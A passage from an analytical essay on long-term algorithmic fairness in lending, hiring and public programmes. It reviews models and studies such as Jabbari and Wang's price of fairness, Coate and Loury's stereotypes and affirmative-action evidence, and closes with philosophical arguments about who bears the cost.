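In the example, the gap limit of 7.5 reduces the lender's profit by 43 per cent. Jabbari and Wang prove that in a single round the share lost can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent as α approaches zero.

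The proof uses a simple case. Everyone in group A has the same score and is certain to repay. Everyone in group B has a very slightly lower score, at which the lender just breaks even. All the profit comes from A, but every loan to A raises A's average score and widens the gap between the groups. If the limit on this gap is strict, the lender must refuse nearly everyone in A and loses almost all its profit.

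This is hard to reconcile with the remark about investment. With the numbers in the proof, people in B repay about 52 per cent of the time, so a loan raises their scores only about a twentieth as much as a loan to someone in A would. The lender could approve all of B at no cost, an option that is not considered in the proof, but that would let it serve only another 5 per cent or so of A. The lender meets the limit almost entirely by refusing people who are certain to repay.

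The groups in that case have no scores in common, but Jabbari and Wang show that a limit can also take nearly all of the lender's profit when groups are almost identical. Suppose 99 per cent of each group have the same score, so low that no sensible lender would approve them. The remaining 1 per cent of A are certain to repay, while those of B repay half the time. Only this 1 per cent matters to the lender's profit. If the lender never approves anyone in the unprofitable and degrading category, a strict enough limit takes nearly all of that profit.

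The condition that the limit be "strict enough" matters a good deal. If a repaid loan adds 10 points, lending to the whole of A's top 1 per cent raises the group's average by 0.1. A regulator that tolerated a gap of one point would not prevent any of these loans. The theorem is a reason to be wary of requiring almost exactly equal averages, but it has little bearing on looser limits.

Jabbari and Wang also give conditions under which the price is lower. Group B must have enough profitable applicants, and lending to B must be able to bring the gap within the limit. However, the guarantee is weak. At best it assures the lender an eighth of its original profit, and the policy behind it lends only to group B.

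### Why the price can fall over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang reach a much more optimistic conclusion about lending that continues for many rounds. They study an investment policy that lends to everyone in the profitable and investment categories and keeps lending to those who repay. They argue that, under certain conditions, the gap between the groups shrinks and the price of fairness falls to roughly the chance that a borrower fails. They describe the early losses as a down payment.

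The investment policy costs the lender little, partly because it does much the same thing as the most profitable long-run policy. A patient lender would make these loans even without a fairness rule. Suppose it lends to an applicant at 55 and stops after the first default. It expects to lose 0.125 on the first loan. The applicant has a 55 per cent chance of repaying and reaching 65, where loans are profitable, so the lender expects to gain 0.069 in the second round and 0.134 in the third. After three rounds, it expects to be ahead by about 0.078.

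Jabbari and Wang's calculation also favours patience, because it does not discount later profits and lets the number of rounds go to infinity. Any finite early loss therefore becomes a negligible share of the total. That loss would still matter to a bank that has to pay for its capital, or to a manager judged on this year's results.

The reason the gap should shrink is less obvious. The investment policy treats people with the same score alike, whatever their group. Higher scorers gain more from each loan because they are more likely to succeed, so the policy helps the leading group more at first. In the example, it approves everyone, and the gap grows from 7.5 to 9.0 in the first round.

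The maximum score eventually reverses this. Once group A's borrowers reach 100, they can rise no further, and group B's borrowers can catch up. Without a maximum, the same policy would keep helping group A more. Some real scores, including credit scores, have a maximum, but wealth does not, so two groups that both have the maximum credit score may still be very unequal in wealth.

Members of the lower group must also keep getting loans long enough to reach the ceiling, and in the example too few do. Of the people who start at 55, 45 per cent default on their first loan, and their scores fall to 45, where the lender no longer approves them. The gap eventually settles at about 9.0 if the lender drops everyone at their first default, and at about 9.2 if it keeps lending to anyone with a score of at least 50. In both cases, it never returns to its starting level.

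The example breaks the theorem's conditions. Jabbari and Wang assume that people in the investment category hardly ever fail. With a gap of 7.5 on a scale of 100, these people would need a repayment rate above 92.5 per cent, and probably well above it. They can still be unprofitable, but only if a default costs the lender more than 12 times what a repaid loan earns. That is plausible for ordinary loans, where a default can lose the whole sum and a repayment earns only the interest. But the assumption that failure is rare does not fit risky applicants like those at 55. The theorem also assumes that each success cuts the chance of the next failure by at least two-thirds, while in the example, moving from 55 to 65 cuts it only from 45 to 35 per cent.

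### The people the policy never selects

Applicants in the unprofitable and degrading category get no loans in any round. This is reasonable, since a loan would be expected to lower their scores, but it means the policy can only close the part of the gap among everyone else.

Suppose 70 per cent of group A score 80 and 30 per cent score 40, while in group B 40 per cent score 80 and 60 per cent score 40. The averages are 68 and 56, a gap of 12. In the best case, everyone at 80 repays every loan and reaches 100. The people at 40 stay where they are. The averages rise to 82 and 64, and the gap grows to 18.

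This case satisfies Jabbari and Wang's stated conditions, yet their theorem implies that the gap should have shrunk. The proof assumes that once the selected borrowers have reached the maximum, only unselected people's scores contribute to the gap. This is correct only if the same share of each group goes unselected. Otherwise, a larger share of one group is at the maximum, which the proof leaves out. The theorem therefore also needs the unselected shares to be equal, which is unlikely for groups with unequal histories.

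A second theorem drops the strong assumptions about failure. Instead, the lender makes many loans to each person before revising their score, so luck averages out. The theorem also assumes that borrowers' scores are expected to rise by at least a point each time. The price of fairness then falls to zero, provided α is large enough to allow for the people who are never selected. The lender must make at least 5(C⁺ − C⁻) log T loans to each person before each revision, where T is the number of rounds. For a swing of 20 points and 100 rounds, that is about 460 loans. No lender works like this, though the idea could fit a system that makes many small decisions, such as assigning short tasks to workers. The proof has the same gap as the first when the share of people who are never selected differs between groups.

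### The simulation and the credit-score data

Jabbari and Wang tested the long-run claim on a simulated population of 1,000,000 people over 100 steps. Group A made up 70 per cent of the population, with an average score of 90, and group B averaged 70. They compared four policies:

- a short-sighted policy that maximised immediate profit
- the investment policy, which maximised expected growth in scores
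- a threshold policy that kept the expected gap within a small limit at each step
- a policy that forced the expected gap to zero at each step

Averaged over five runs, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than all three alternatives. A smaller simulation, with 10,000 people and 50 steps, showed the same pattern in the gap, but with more noise. The chance of success rose linearly with the score, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions, so the result does not depend on every assumption holding exactly.

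The winning policy planned ahead and had no fairness rule. The two policies that limited the gap chose step by step, as the profit-seeking policy did. The simulation is good evidence that planning ahead can improve results in this model, but weaker evidence about how much a gap limit worsens them, because no policy combined such a limit with planning ahead.

The payoffs as printed also conflict with the paper's assumption that the extractive category is empty. In the baseline case, the lender gains 2 and the borrower's score rises 2 points when a loan is repaid, while the lender loses 2 and the borrower's score falls 14 points after a default. These payoffs would put most of group B in the extractive category. The two losses have probably been swapped. If so, a loan raises a score of 90 by 1.6 points on average and a score of 70 by only 0.8. The gap would widen until group A approached 100,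 so the ceiling would again explain why it closes.

Jabbari and Wang tested the rule on real data for only one round, using FICO credit scores with white people as group A and Black people as group B. As expected, the loss from following the rule shrank as the limit became looser, and no policy could meet some of the strict limits. The limit had to be looser for the real scores than for the simulated ones before the loss disappeared. The claim that the loss disappears over time therefore rests on the theorems and the simulated population.

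### How far the refused must climb

Other researchers have proposed rules about people's circumstances that do not compare averages. Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, look at the people a system rejects and ask how many could get accepted next time with a reasonable effort. Their rule requires this share to be the same in each group. For a single score with a threshold τ_g for group g, and an effort that can add up to δ points, it is

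P(x + δ ≥ τ_g given x < τ_g, G = a) = P(x + δ ≥ τ_g given x < τ_g, G = b)

With more than one feature, the rule counts only changes that improve a person's actual prospects. If a borrower raises her income, that counts. A change in her marital status does not, because it might affect the software's decision but would not make her any better at repaying. Age does not count either, because nobody can change it. The designer can also weight the features by how hard they are to change, since publishing another paper takes a graduate-school applicant more work than raising a grade.

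The main alternatives measure effort differently. *Equal recourse* compares the average effort that rejected people in each group would need, so a few people very far from the threshold can dominate the result. When Guldogan and colleagues added a few extreme cases to one group, the equal-recourse classifier's error rate on everyone else rose from 0.1 to 2 per cent, while their own classifier's stayed at 0.1 per cent. *Bounded effort* counts the people who could cross the threshold as a share of the whole group, including those already accepted, so it also depends on how many people in each group were rejected.

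Meeting the new rule reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. On Californian census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, they calculated the share of rejected men and the share of rejected women who could improve, and compared each with the share for both sexes combined. One version of their method cut the larger of the two differences from 3.1 to 0.6 percentage points and raised the error rate from 18.4 to 19.3 per cent.

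Four simulations, each starting from a different pair of groups, ran for several rounds. Rejected people improved their scores, with those nearest the threshold making the most effort. The groups' score distributions converged faster under equal improvability than under equal selection rates or the other effort-based rules.

Some of their own mathematics is a reason for caution about this result. If both groups' scores follow a normal curve with the same spread, the rule puts each threshold equally far from its own group's average, which makes selection rates equal too. People in both groups then face the same distances to the threshold and make the same efforts, so both averages rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. The one simulation with equal spreads avoided this only because the researchers capped errors at 10 per cent, whereas meeting the rule exactly would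 have meant errors of about 19 per cent at the start.

In the lending example, the profit-seeking policy already satisfies equal improvability. Everyone it refuses, in either group, has a score of 55 and needs 5 more points to reach 60. But it refuses half of group A and four-fifths of group B, and leaves the widest gap in the table. Equal improvability gives the people refused in each group an equal chance of recovering, regardless of how many there are. That is worth having, but it is a small part of what advocates of substantive equality want.

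### Equal gains and equal levels

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) propose *qualification gain parity*, a rule that requires the groups' average gains in qualifications, added up over all rounds, to be equal. If gain is defined as the change in score, the rule preserves the initial gap. In the lending example, it has the same effect as a gap limit of 7.5. Each group gains 1.2 points, and the cheapest way to comply is again to refuse 60 per cent of A's high scorers.

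The result depends on how the designer measures gains. In their loan simulations, Lear and Zhang cube the score because, they argue, progress gets harder near the top. A step from level 8 to level 9 then counts more than 11 times as much as a step from 2 to 3. The lower-scoring group needs many more steps to match the other group's total, so a rule requiring equal gains can narrow the gap after all.

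They also offer a version that accounts for the starting gap. It estimates what each person's qualifications would have been in each group and adds the difference to the later gains. Parity then requires later gains to make up for the head start, which is close to setting the gap limit at zero. The estimate assumes that nothing else influences both a person's group and their qualifications. It also depends on imagining the same person with a different race or sex, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such comparisons make sense.

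Their causal analysis divides the difference in gains into three components. The direct effect is the immediate difference that loans make to people's scores. The delayed effect arises because earlier loans moved people to scores from which they later rise or fall at different rates. The third component is the difference that would have appeared if the lender had never approved anyone.

This division helps decide who should pay to close a gap. A duty to correct only one's own share, like the one Ho and Xiang propose, requires separating what a lender did from what would have happened anyway. The first two components do that for decisions the lender makes from now on, but they don't cover loans it wrongly refused 20 years ago, whose effects are already in the starting scores.

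Lear and Zhang connect the direct effect to *benefit fairness*, a rule from Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim that people who would benefit equally from a decision should have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. The two aims agree when the groups' members stand to benefit to similar degrees, and can conflict otherwise. In the lending example, approving everyone who scores 80 satisfies benefit fairness, since each can expect to gain 6 points, but group A gains more in total because more of its members score 80. Refusing most of A's high scorers equalises the groups' gains but breaks benefit fairness, because equally promising applicants in B all get their loans.

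They tested their methods in a simulated bank, with repayment rates estimated from two sets of real loan data. Policies trained for equal gains left smaller differences in gains than three alternatives, but they acknowledge that this is unsurprising because the alternatives had other goals. Profits were fairly competitive, though adding benefit fairness tended to reduce them. Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed one. A lender can quickly alter who gets a loan but has less control over what happens to people afterwards.

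In one of the three settings, both groups start with the same scores, but outside forces push one group's scores down more often. To equalize gains, the lender must then offset a decline it did not cause. That may be a reasonable requirement on a substantive view, but on a restorative view the responsibility should fall on whoever is pushing the scores down.

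## Whether equal decisions lead to equal populations

Supporters of parity rules often expect the score gap between groups to shrink if institutions treat the groups equally for long enough. If equal decisions do eventually close the gap, nobody needs to limit it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, whose results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how a decision affects the person it concerns. A smaller body of evidence comes from cases where governments imposed or withdrew preferences for disadvantaged groups.

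### How a stereotype can survive equal hiring

The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled an employer who cannot see whether applicants are qualified and relies on an imperfect test. Workers train only if the better chance of a job is worth the cost. Following the restatement by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, the share of a group that trains is

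π = H(w(t − f))

Here w is the extra pay, t and f are the chances that trained and untrained workers get a job, and H(c) is the share of the group whose training costs at most c. Workers have no reason to train if employers hire everybody or nobody.

Suppose the job pays an extra $10,000, and training costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000 in both groups. The test gives 30 per cent of trained applicants a high mark and the rest a middling one. It gives 60 per cent of untrained applicants a low mark and the rest a middling one. The employer wants to hire people with a given mark only if at least 60 per cent of them are trained.

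The employer expects most workers in group A to train, and hires those with high or middling marks. Training raises an A worker's chance of getting the job from 40 to 100 per cent, which is worth $6,000, so 60 per cent train. The employer expects most workers in group B not to train, and hires only those with high marks. Training raises a B worker's chance from zero to 30 per cent, which is worth $3,000, so 30 per cent train. Both expectations are accurate, but they are also the only reason the groups train at different rates.

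Suppose a law now requires equal selection rates. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, so raising B's rate is cheaper for the employer than lowering A's. This can end in two ways.

| | Group A | B before the law | B if the stereotype ends | B if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 60% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Hired | 76% | 9% | 76% | 76% |
| Trained, among those hired | 79% | 100% | 79% | 53% |

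The stereotype ends if the employer starts hiring B applicants with middling marks, because training is then worth $6,000 to them too. It survives if the employer still assumes that too few B applicants are trained and also hires a third of those with low marks to reach the required number. An untrained B worker then has a 60 per cent chance of the job, so training is worth only $4,000. Coate and Loury call this result patronising. If the law lapsed, the employer would go back to rejecting B applicants with middling marks, whereas nothing would change if the stereotype had ended.

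Requiring equal true positive rates would not prevent the bad case, because the employer already hires every trained worker in both groups. Requiring equal error rates would prevent it, because the employer could no longer give untrained workers a better chance of being hired in B than in A. But this works only if training costs the two groups the same.

### Whether selection helps the person selected

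In Coate and Loury's model, people respond to the rule before the employer chooses. A loan also changes the borrower's circumstances afterwards. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues studied this effect over one round of lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their credit example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a repayment chance of at least 80 per cent to break even.

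Applicants between those two figures would benefit from loans that the lender refuses. A parity rule helps if it extends lending to them but not to applicants below the lower figure. Suppose that in the lower-scoring group, 20 per cent of people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, another 20 per cent have a 70 per cent chance, and the rest have a 50 per cent chance.

| Share of the group approved | Change in its average score |
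|---|---|
| 20% (profit only) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% | −3.0 |

Equal selection rates can therefore improve the group's position, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how high a rate the lender adopts in response to the other group's scores. When Liu and her co-authors applied their figures to American credit scores, equal selection rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal true positive rates produced about the same result as seeking profit alone. The repayment rates came from data, but the researchers chose the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default. A smaller loss for default would make equal selection rates look better.

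### When groups converge

We cannot tell from one round of decisions where two groups will end up. If the groups respond to decisions in the same way and there is only one level at which a group stops changing, both will eventually reach that level wherever they start. If there are several such levels, such as 30 and 60 per cent in the hiring example, a group that starts behind can stay behind.

In *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2019), Hussein Mouzannar and colleagues looked for the conditions under which equal selection rates lead to equally qualified groups. In some cases, the groups become equal under an institution that ignores group membership, and requiring equal selection rates can undo that equality. In cases they consider more realistic, an unconstrained institution leaves the groups unequal. Requiring equal selection rates may then make the groups equal, but possibly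 at a lower level of qualification than before. They also identify conditions under which the requirement both equalises the groups and raises their qualifications.

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They track each group's average chance of repaying, μ, with the equation

μ(next) = β × s × m + ν × (1 − s)

where s is the share of the group that gets loans and m is the average chance of repaying among those people. The constant β, at most one, allows for defaults doing more harm than repayments do good, and ν is the level towards which refusals pull the group. A lender that maximises its returns from each group separately can drive the groups apart, but any of a broad class of equal-treatment rules brings them together.

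That result depends on giving both groups the same β and ν, so that they differ only in their starting points. It also requires the lender to estimate repayment correctly. Williams and Kolter find that if the lender misjudges one group more than the other, the groups do not converge, even under a fair rule.

Xueru Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, explain why the same rule can have opposite effects. Acceptance may help people qualify in the future, as when a job provides experience, or it may weaken their motivation to stay qualified. A rule that lowers the acceptance threshold for the weaker group tends to narrow the gap between groups if the first effect is larger and to widen it if the second is larger. The direction also depends on whether the groups differ in how they respond to decisions or in how well their records reflect their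 abilities. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger in a particular job or loan market.

Feedback can also make a fairer rule better for the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare policies that give different weights to fairness, after each has changed the population it applies to. They consider a version of fairness that never lowers any group's acceptance rate. If lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them cheaper to serve next time than refusing them would, a policy that gives fairness little weight does worse than some fairer policy. The numbers from Liu and her co-authors fit this condition, because an applicant at the break-even point, who has an 80 per cent chance of repaying, can expect to gain 30 points.

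But borrowers do not always gain when the lender does. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender that measures its losses by wrong predictions can benefit when borrowers become less qualified, because people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the general mechanism steering, in which an institution makes its predictions more accurate by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict instead of by learning about them.

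In the 200-step simulations in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a rule that maximised immediate profit always earned the most and kept inequality high. A rule designed for long-term fairness also made money, but less.

### Who keeps applying

Most of these models assume that everyone keeps applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which people can stop. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics drawn from American census data, and the men start out wealthier. Repaying a loan increases the borrower's wealth. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had loans approved, so a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying.

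Palit and colleagues trained software to make lending decisions with different aims, then ran it for 3,000 periods of 200 decision steps each. The table gives averages over ten runs for the software that accounted for how its lending affected later applications.

| Aim in addition to profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth for each unit gained by women |
|---|---|---|---|
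| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Reduce the gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Reduce the gap in average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

Equalising true positive rates achieved little. The lender met the rule early and then went back to maximising profit. Equally creditworthy men and women had the same chance of approval, but men filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan each period peaked at roughly 5 to 7 per cent and then fell to 1.8 per cent. Between 15 and 26 per cent of each sex never got a loan under the aims based on true positive rates, while almost everybody got one under the wealth-gap aim.

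The lender that aimed to narrow the wealth gap still earned only about two-thirds of the maximum profit at the end of a long simulation, although Jabbari and Wang's theorems suggest that the price of fairness should shrink over time. Narrowing the gap also depended on the learning method. A standard method that ignored the effect on applications left an average gap of 745, with women's wealth growing five times as fast as men's.

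Individual runs could still end with large gaps under another aim, raising whichever group's true positive rate was lower, although it seems to come second with an average gap of only 208. That average must combine runs that favoured men with runs that favoured women, because the standard deviation across the ten runs was 1,329, which would be impossible if no gap were negative.

The simulator's assumptions favor generous lending more than those of Liu et al.'s model, because a default never makes the borrower poorer. Extra loans can cost the lender money but cannot hurt the people who receive them, so part of the case for including everyone is built into the simulator. Each person's chance of default is also fixed, so growing richer never makes anyone a safer borrower. The finding about applications is more useful, because a real lender could check whether one group is applying less each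 year.

### When equal money buys unequal results

Equal shares can also produce unequal populations because, as Sen argued, people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Suppose two communities split a budget of 20 equally. If one turns each unit of money into 2 units of welfare and the other turns it into 1, the first ends up with 20 units of welfare and the second with 10.

| Division of the money | Welfare in each community | Total |
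|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 and 10 | 30 |
| 6.7 and 13.3 | 13.3 and 13.3 | 26.7 |

When two communities get equal shares of a budget, doubling the budget also doubles the gap between their results. Equal results require giving more money to the community that gets less out of it, which lowers the total result across both.

Simonetto and Notarnicola (2022), in *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability*, test whether equal decisions lead to equal populations in a scenario with nine countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A humanitarian organisation divides health funding among the countries every year for ten years, and the budget rises by half over that time. The organisation tries to bring each country's life expectancy close to the average of its neighbours. Simonetto and Notarnicola then add equal funding as a second aim and gradually give it more weight.

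Even a small weight on equal funding made life expectancy less equal, while the countries' average life expectancy hardly changed. In the example of two communities, the total does change. The results probably differ because no country could receive less than its starting budget, so only the new money could be distributed.

Equal funding necessarily produces unequal results if countries convert money into health at different rates. Simonetto and Notarnicola estimated these rates by fitting a line to health spending and life expectancy from 1985 to 2015. They acknowledge that nobody has proved in general that the spending caused the longer lives. If a country's life expectancy rose partly because of peace or cleaner water, the model overestimates the effect of extra health spending there.

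### Disadvantages that do not wash out

Somerstep and his co-authors find that an employer cannot make two groups equally productive while treating them equally if it hires on a single test score with one threshold per group. If the test works the same way for both groups, the employer must use the same threshold for both to equalize error rates, so both have the same reason to improve. A group that starts with less skill, or finds it harder to acquire, will still end up behind.

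An employer that assesses many skills can weight them differently for each group. It can reward learnable skills in a way that encourages the group that is behind to train, then adjust the weights on skills that people cannot change until the groups' error rates match. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, with enough skills of both kinds, some policies produce equal productivity, selection rates and error rates in the long run. Parity rules no longer conflict once productivity is equal.

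They present this as a way to achieve the aims of algorithmic reparation without discriminating against the advantaged group. This holds for the group statistics, but an individual may disagree, because two applicants with identical interview results can have different chances of a job if the employer applies different weights to their groups. The theory also doesn't cover people who apply before the population settles down, and it requires the employer to know how workers will respond to each set of weights.

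In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) instead assume that some inequalities persist. People decide whether to meet a requirement, such as paying their taxes or gaining a qualification, and one group may always find this harder. The institution can change how much a favourable decision is worth, which the paper calls the *stakes*. This is w in the hiring formula.

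In one example, the cost of complying follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. A negative cost means the person would comply even with nothing at stake. Suppose people who comply have an 80 per cent chance of a favourable decision and others have a 20 per cent chance, whichever group they belong to. If the stakes are 1 for everybody, 73 per cent of X and 34 per cent of Y comply. A favourable decision is then correct 91 per cent of the time in X but only 68 per cent in Y. To bring Y up to X's level, the institution would have to raise Y's stakes to about 2.7.

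An employer would therefore have to pay workers in Y a bonus more than two and a half times as large for the same qualification. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group has uniformly higher costs and the institution wants both equal error rates and decisions that mean the same thing in each group. When neither group has uniformly higher costs, equal stakes can be enough, though sometimes only by discouraging people from complying.

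Neither paper tests whether such disadvantages last. Penn and Patty assume that costs are fixed, while Somerstep and his co-authors let people improve but leave the cost of improving unchanged. Better schools or cheaper training, the kind of reform Green prefers, could bring the groups' costs closer together. The employer would then not need to treat the groups differently.

### Helping the worst-off first

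*Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) considers individual need rather than parity between groups. It considers an agency that can help only some people in each round. The people it helps become better off, and the rest become worse off. Compared with people who are badly off, those already doing well gain at least as much from help and lose no more without it.

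Suppose the agency can help three people out of ten. A well-off person gains 4 with help and loses 0.5 without it, while a badly off person gains 3 with help and loses 1 without it. Help therefore makes a difference of 4.5 to the well-off and 4 to the badly off. An agency that maximizes the immediate effect keeps helping the same three well-off people. The other seven end up badly off, and average welfare then rises by 0.5 a round. An agency that always helps whoever is worst off does less good at first. But once it has made everybody well-off, nobody loses more than 0.5 without help, and average welfare rises by 0.85 a round.

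This works only if the budget is large enough. To hold a person steady, the agency must help them in at least a share g/(f + g) of the rounds, where f is what they gain with help and g is what they lose without it. The badly off in the example need help in at least a quarter of the rounds, and the agency can help 30 per cent of people in each round. If it had money to help only one person per round, it could not hold everybody steady even if they all gained and lost at the well-off rates. Helping the worst-off would then eventually lead to an average loss of 0.6 a round, compared with 0.5 if the agency kept one well-off person from declining.

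Wu and colleagues prove the general result for both cases. Their simulations take people's starting positions from a US Census Bureau survey, but the theorem depends on assumptions about gains and losses that the survey cannot confirm. The theorem also compares growth over an unlimited future, so it is of little use to an agency with a five-year budget. The budget condition is the most useful part for an actual programme, because officials can estimate how quickly people fall behind without help and how many they can afford to reach.

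### What happened when preferences began or ended

Coate and Loury's model suggests testing whether preferential hiring has changed how employers and workers behave by checking whether its effects last after the obligation ends. If the policy only made employers fill quotas, hiring from the preferred group should fall back.

Conrad Miller tested this in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017). American companies with large federal contracts must adopt affirmative action plans, and the obligation ends when they stop contracting. Miller compared workplaces that came under the rules, or left them, at different times. Five years after the rules first applied, the Black share of a workplace's employees was 0.8 percentage points higher on average. That share kept growing at a similar pace after the obligation ended.

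This is evidence against the patronising outcome, at least for these employers, but weaker evidence that the population changed. Miller attributes part of the persistence to better methods of screening applicants, which would let employers find Black workers who were already qualified. Companies also choose whether to seek federal contracts, and a former contractor may hope to win another contract. The increase of 0.8 points is worthwhile but far from equality.

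Zachary Bleemer's *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (2022) studies the effects of a proposition that, from 1998, banned race-based affirmative action in admissions at California's public universities. Bleemer followed people who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 and compared the change in outcomes for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants with the change for white and Asian applicants.

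After the ban, the first set of applicants went to less selective colleges and completed fewer degrees. Their wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by about 5 per cent, mainly because Hispanic applicants earned less. Critics of affirmative action had predicted the opposite because they thought preferences put students on courses too hard for them. Liu and her co-authors similarly warn that a group can receive too many loans. In this case the universities had not reached the point where preferences do harm, and selection helped applicants.

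A later study found a less uniform pattern. *The Long-Run Impacts of Banning Affirmative Action in US Higher Education* (Francisca Antman, Brian Duncan and Michael Lovenheim, 2024) used census surveys to compare several states before and after bans. Relative to white women, women from under-represented minorities became less likely to finish college or have a job, and their earnings fell. Hispanic women accounted for most of these declines. The results for men were mixed, and some estimates suggested that Black men might have done better in the labour market after the bans.

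The field studies show that preferences can have lasting benefits, and that in California selection helped many of the people selected. They don't show that two groups will converge under a parity rule, partly because the policies were not parity rules. Universities gave some applicants an advantage, and contractors had to set goals and make an effort to meet them. The studies also don't show how a bank's approvals affect its later applicants, because university admission carries no risk of default, as a loan does. The claims that populations converge, split or settle at a lower level still come from models.

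### Estimating the effect before deployment

An institution usually cannot wait a decade to find out which model it resembles. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) shows how to forecast part of the effect from existing records. Its example is an employment service that uses risk scores to decide who gets a place on a training programme.

To predict long-term unemployment among women under a new policy, they divide women into types by work history and other characteristics. For each type x and programme d, they calculate

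P_old(unemployed given woman, x, d) × P_old(x given woman) × P_new(d given woman, x)

and add up the results. The first factor is how often such women stayed unemployed after that programme in the past. The second is how common they are among unemployed women. Both come from the records. The third is the chance that the new policy will send them to the programme, which the designer of the policy can specify. The same calculation for men gives the predicted gender gap.

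The forecast is reliable only under certain conditions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the choice of programme and the result.
- The policy sends nobody to a programme that people like them never entered before.
- The programmes remain as effective as they were.
- The mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

The last condition excludes the feedback that most of the models are about. The method predicts what happens to the people a policy serves now, but not how those outcomes affect who the next claimants are. Zezulka and Genin defend this by arguing that far more people are employed than unemployed, so the service has little influence on who loses a job next. Their argument is reasonable for a national labour market, but much less so for a lender whose past customers often apply again.

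They applied the method to Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003. In the full data, 43.6 per cent of women and 39.7 per cent of men became long-term unemployed. Vocational and computer training each cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, while job-search and employment programmes seemed to raise it slightly. The simulation then assigned 32,148 people to programmes using ordinary risk scores, scores adjusted towards equal selection rates, and scores adjusted towards equal true positive rates.

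Both adjustments left a larger gender gap in unemployment than the ordinary scores. Under the ordinary scores, women got more of the places on effective courses because their predicted risks were higher. The adjusted scores brought women's predicted risks closer to men's, so women and men got about equal shares of the places. Unemployment then fell by similar amounts for both sexes, and the gap stayed roughly the same. Kuppler and colleagues had described this danger using an invented employment agency, and the Swiss study found it using real people's histories and the estimated effects of real programmes.

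Zezulka and Genin also tested an Austrian proposal to concentrate help on people with middling prospects, on the theory that the worst-off would not benefit enough to justify the cost. It was no more efficient than the Flemish approach, which prioritises people at the highest risk of unemployment. They got better and more equal results by estimating how much each programme would help each person, instead of using the risk of unemployment to predict how well training would work.

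A successful programme can also make fair software look unfair. Suppose the software correctly flags many women as high-risk, they get good training and most find jobs. The records will then show many women with high scores who did not stay unemployed, which looks like a high false-alarm rate. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that software with equal error rates in training will no longer have them once it changes decisions. An auditor who checks only error rates might therefore mark the service down for helping these women.

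The Swiss forecast assumes that training remains as effective when more people receive it. If a course mainly helps its graduates beat other job seekers to the same vacancies, expanding it will do less than forecast. The service could check for this by expanding courses in some towns before others and counting how many people find work, both among those who got a place and among those who did not.

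## Present applicants, future groups and who bears the cost

People who agree on the forecasts can still disagree about who should be made worse off to close a gap. Suppose everyone accepts that a lender could equalise two groups' average scores in ten years by refusing some good applicants from the group that is ahead. The people it refuses this year are not the people who gain later, and a forecast cannot show whether that is fair to them.

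### The applicant who would have repaid

Ruth belongs to group A, has a score of 80 and wants a loan to open a bakery. She would repay it, but the lender turns her down because her success would raise group A's average.

Adding up the benefits to other people does not obviously answer her complaint. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects, so we should compare complaints one at a time instead of summing them. Suppose Ruth loses her bakery so that each of 1,000 people in group B gains a tenth of a point. Together they gain 100 points, but none of them gains as much from the rule as Ruth loses.

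The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the opposite conclusion in the 1970s, when white applicants objected to affirmative action in university admissions. He argued that nobody has a right to a place at law school, or to have the school choose by test scores. A school uses test scores because they serve its purposes, and it is free to adopt others. Applicants can demand only that the school give their interests the same weight as everybody else's when it chooses its rule. By this argument, Ruth's score entitles her to a loan only if the lender has adopted a rule of lending to people with her score.

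Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, supports part of this reply. He thinks people whose advantages come from luck, such as fertile land or inborn talent, may have no principled objection to giving them up. But he adds that this does not show that anyone should take them away. The lender still needs a good reason to refuse Ruth.

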